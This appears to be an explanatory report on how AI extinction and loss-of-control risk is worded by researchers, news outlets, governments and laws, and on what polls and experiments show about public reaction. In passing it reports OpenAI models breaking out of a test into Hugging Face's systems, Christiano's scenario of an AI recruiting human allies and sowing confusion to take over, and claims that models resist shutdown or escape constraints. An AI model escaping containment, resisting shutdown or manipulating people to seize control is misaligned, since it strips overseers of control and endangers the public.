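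Some reports combined Hubinger's and Coxon's statements. Chen's headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), put Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date, although the summary underneath credits the number to Hubinger. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year period to the departing researcher and called him a safety researcher. AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) got the attribution right. Maxwell did too, but wrote that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post.

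Two days after the resignation, Christiano joined in. Semafor reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, he gave numbers in interviews and in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto.

| Speaker | Outcome | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI kills everyone | "could"; no number | By the end of the decade |
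| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next ten years |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | Very near term |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | About 10% | Next year |
| Christiano, November | People are "dead or enslaved", or collateral damage disrupts their lives | Maybe 20% | Within a year |

Hubinger gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Christiano also gave 10%, but for a takeover, which some or many people might survive, and within one year. On Greenblatt's original estimate, a 10% chance of takeover means a 2.5% chance of extinction, and on Christiano's figures that risk would arise within a single year. Christiano's warning was therefore arguably more urgent, although he used the milder term.

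The reaction to Coxon and Hubinger was mostly about how people who believed this could go on building AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, saw what others might call hypocrisy as a trap: everyone involved seemed to think the risk was real, but each company feared that if it stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

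Two security experts quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) were calmer. They did not dispute that extinction was possible, but preferred to talk about harms that companies can already observe and try to prevent. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits noted that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. That July, for example, OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Dinaburg declined to predict the future, but thought better security might be a more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring, and warned that 10,000 coordinated agents would eventually get past defences designed for human attackers.

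Amodei, who had signed the statement about extinction three years earlier, also described a nearer danger. According to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he called for the industry to slow down days after the resignation and warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months.

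Christiano's choice of words did not make coverage of him gentler. Semafor ran his September warning under a headline about human extinction. His November lectures were largely about control. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported his description of an AI that recruits human allies and makes it hard for the public to tell whether AI, a company or the government caused a crisis. But Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, called his appearance "bizarre" and asked why someone who believed this would sit on OpenAI's board.

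Wilkins also wrote that the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" might be a coin toss. But in the quotation that follows, Christiano gives no time limit, and he applies the coin flip only to a case where companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano had used harsh language himself, so the reporter did not invent "dead or enslaved". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he called for companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

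### The wording of governments and laws

Rishi Sunak used both kinds of language as British prime minister. In a speech in London on 26 October 2023, he quoted the 2023 statement and also spoke of a risk that "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He placed that risk among the most unlikely and extreme cases and told people not to lose sleep over it.

Six days later, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not mention extinction, probably because governments as far apart as the United States and China needed wording they could all accept. A wish for terms that a court could test does not explain the choice, since they set no threshold for "catastrophic".

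The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Bengio, discusses the danger under the heading of loss of control. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues noted that some experts thought a loss of control could, at worst, lead to the extinction of humanity. Bengio was summarising the evidence for a large panel whose members disagreed. He was not avoiding the word out of timidity, since he had signed the 2023 statement in his own name.

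Being able to test for a risk matters more in rules that companies have to follow. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to assess the risk of loss of control, which the code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. There is no comparable test for extinction, but an engineer can test whether a model resists a shutdown command, even though passing would not prove that a later model is safe.

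California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further and counts the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
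- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the threshold of 50 deaths in SB 53. A low threshold makes sense for a law, because a duty that applied only after extinction would be useless. It also means that "catastrophic" in SB 53 can describe an event much smaller than the pandemics and nuclear wars in the 2023 statement.

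The need for a legal test explains the definition, but not why California's legislators left extinction out of their reasons for passing SB 53. They gave those reasons in the law's opening findings, which impose no duties and mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Politics probably played a part. Soares had urged the drafters of an earlier bill, SB 1047, to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed that bill, one of the drafters told Soares that his advice had been dead wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from the veto, but admitted that it did not show which of them was right.

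Andy Burnham, now the British prime minister, called in a speech on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Sunak had quoted the word "extinction" while reassuring people that the danger was remote, whereas Burnham emphasised human control and treated the danger as close. The British government's wording has become milder since 2023, but the government has become more alarmed about how soon trouble might come.

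Some official publications do raise the subject of human survival. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Three years earlier, China had accepted the milder "catastrophic" at Bletchley, where the wording needed the agreement of 27 other countries. A party journal can more easily use stronger language because its essays need no such agreement and no court will have to apply them.

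## What polls and experiments show about the public

Campaigners and governments choose their words partly by guessing how people will react. MIRI expects blunt wording to move people. Some AI ethics researchers worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs.

### The distraction charge

Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell, another AI ethics researcher, made this complaint before the 2023 statement. In their reply to the pause letter, they also objected that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the damage AI was already doing. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles risk, quotes this line and disputes it.

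Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, responded to the 2023 statement on the day it came out. They accepted that a future AI system might go rogue and wipe out humanity, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They reasoned that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, then inequality, concentrated harm and the loss of freedom should come first, because people can already act on them. They also argued that a "rogue human" using AI would be a threat much sooner than a rogue AI, and that rules aimed at rogue AI could give more power to the companies whose leaders had signed.

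The choice Lazar and colleagues offered leaves out a danger that is some years away but takes just as long to prevent. They also assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was far off, which was a reasonable guess in 2023 but is less reasonable now that Christiano gives a 10% chance of a takeover within a year. Their essay is mainly about what deserves priority, but researchers can test whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms.

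### Testing the charge on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

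Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the average change among people who read about existential risks.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
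| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Almost all the ratings of immediate harms also rose. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A drop would be expected if warnings about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, but it did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more people. In every group, people thought AI was more capable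 of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But it covers one sitting with five headlines, not years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

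### Money, headlines and lawmakers' time

A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation or parliamentary committee can't spend the same money or time on both rogue AI and facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

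There is less evidence on whether extinction warnings draw policymakers and funders away from AI's present harms, and most of it suggests they don't. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. A House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

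The best example on the other side is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with other risks. Hoes and Gilardi cite research that found alarmist coverage of AI in British headlines often took up existential themes, but that doesn't show that those stories replaced other stories.

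*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, because attention to those harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. That conclusion is probably right, but the growth alone doesn't prove it. Interest in all AI topics rose after ChatGPT appeared, and present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

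### Agreeing with the 2023 statement

Most Americans agree with the 2023 statement when pollsters read it to them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in 2023 that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In July of that year, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the same sentence for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed.

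In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then asked people who disagreed to explain why. Of these, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them still thought it might be dangerous in other ways. Many others argued that different threats were more imminent, and about 9% thought people would keep AI under control. The word "extinction" put off some of the people who disagreed, but a milder word would not have answered most of the objections.

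Nor do these figures show how many people expect extinction, since people also support preparing for a nuclear war that they don't expect.

### How far the wording moves the answer

Pollsters have worded their questions about the danger in many ways. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern for human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked whether extinction was likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey YouGov conducted for Yahoo News that asked separately about destruction and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about "significant harm to humanity", and YouGov has asked since 2023 about "the end of the human race on Earth".

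| What people said | Sample and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | US adults, published 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |
| Very or somewhat likely that AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | 63% |
| Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | The same 1,770 adults | 53% |
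| Very likely that advanced AI will do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | US adults, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | About 50% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 20,810 US adults, April 2023 (YouGov) | 46% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 (Jain) | 27% |

In one poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans were worried about AI and human survival, but in another, barely a quarter thought extinction was likely, so advocates and sceptics can both truthfully cite polls that suit their case. Much of the gap arises because the first poll asked about concern and the second about likelihood. Someone may think extinction very improbable and still be very concerned about it because it would be so bad. Quinnipiac also asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival,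 which is easy to accept.

The 53% and 27% are harder to reconcile, because both are about likelihood. Some people may picture a ruined civilisation with survivors and count that as "destroy humanity" but not as "go extinct". But the polls also differ in their dates, samples and probably their answer options, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the wording.

Comparing answers from the same people avoids some of these problems. In the Yahoo News survey, loss of control drew ten points more than destruction. This gap is consistent with people understanding that humans might lose control of AI and survive. It also suggests that somewhat more people already believe a warning about loss of control than one about destruction.

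News reports blur these differences further. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same day. Both articles probably describe the same poll, in which case the Common Dreams headline presented "at least a moderate risk" as "fear".

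YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race, so its polls can show a trend. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned. In late 2024 the figure was 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. The 2023 statement appeared between those two polls, so it did not produce a lasting rise in public concern. Concern grew again during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

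Even people who expect the worst rarely treat AI as a leading political issue. In the poll for The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that high. Jain describes this in the headline as not caring, which goes too far, since voters can care about issues outside their top two. Other worries are also more common than extinction. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation and 83% for privacy (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).

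In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, as Lazar and colleagues are, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The poll also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many more people therefore support regulation than believe extinction is likely.

### Whether warnings change minds

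Polls record what people already think. To find out whether a warning changes their views, researchers have to survey people before and after they hear it, or compare people who heard different messages.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were human changes how people see it. They gave American volunteers seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". For most questions, the evidence favoured no effect.

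Another group read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterward, the 97 people in the final sample had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to the subject of the warnings, whether humans might lose control of AI.

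Hou and colleagues judged the "Doomsday" group by how its own answers changed after the reading. They asked different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order, so some of that change may come from the questions. They asked the same question about society both times, so that result is more trustworthy. The experiment suggests that substance affects readers more than style. That doesn't make the choice between "extinction" and "loss of control" unimportant, because changing those words changes the claim itself.

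In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much blunter message. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

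The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move in jumps. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

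The participants had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and there was no comparison group. Soares both gave the talk and helped write the study, and some listeners may have felt they ought to agree with him. The question also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", on the assumption that companies carry on largely unimpeded, so a 70% answer might come from someone who expects most people to survive under the rule of machines. The study shows that a blunt talk followed by a long discussion can move an interested audience a little, but it can't show that the word "extinction" caused the change.

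The Harvard survey also shows that agreement with the 2023 statement is a poor guide to someone's estimate of the risk. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the statement and 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% did both.

### Tests of competing messages

Advocacy groups have compared messages more directly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

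In the message test, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth of six. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people did not reject every message about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did badly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast AI can improve, and struggle to relate to something outside their experience. These explanations come from earlier psychology, and the test did not check them. Trippenbach and colleagues also doubt that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can work on most of the public.

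The result is still a problem for MIRI. But the test ranks messages against each other, so a warning about extinction could persuade many people and still come last if other warnings, such as one about their children, persuade more. Someone who wants a law on chatbots for teenagers can switch to the most persuasive message, but someone who wants to stop superintelligence may find that a campaign about jobs builds support for a different goal.

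*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July 2026 the firm cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and listeners no longer thought the message sounded like fearmongering. Most had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

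Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a real incident plausibly strengthens a warning more than a famous name does, especially since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In July the groups supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need to convince anyone that extinction is possible.

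No published experiment appears to have varied only the word used for the risk. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, Trippenbach and colleagues varied whole messages, and Engagious varied the evidence. A proper test would give people the same short warning from the same speaker, with "extinction", "catastrophe" or "loss of control" chosen at random. It would also include a group that read no warning, and it should leave out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war that misled Schneier.

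More people might agree with a warning of "catastrophe" simply because it claims less, so asking about agreement would not be enough. All participants should answer the same questions about how likely each outcome is, how much they trust the speaker, how worried they are about present harms, and whether they would support a particular law despite its costs. By a standard calculation, about 1,500 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 55% support for that law. Four groups would require about 6,000 people, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

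To test Greenblatt's worry about overstatement, researchers should have half the people in each group also read a reply from an expert who thinks many humans would survive, then question everyone again a few weeks later. If "extinction" does better than a milder word at first but loses more trust after the reply, campaigners who expect opponents to answer them would have a reason to choose the milder word.
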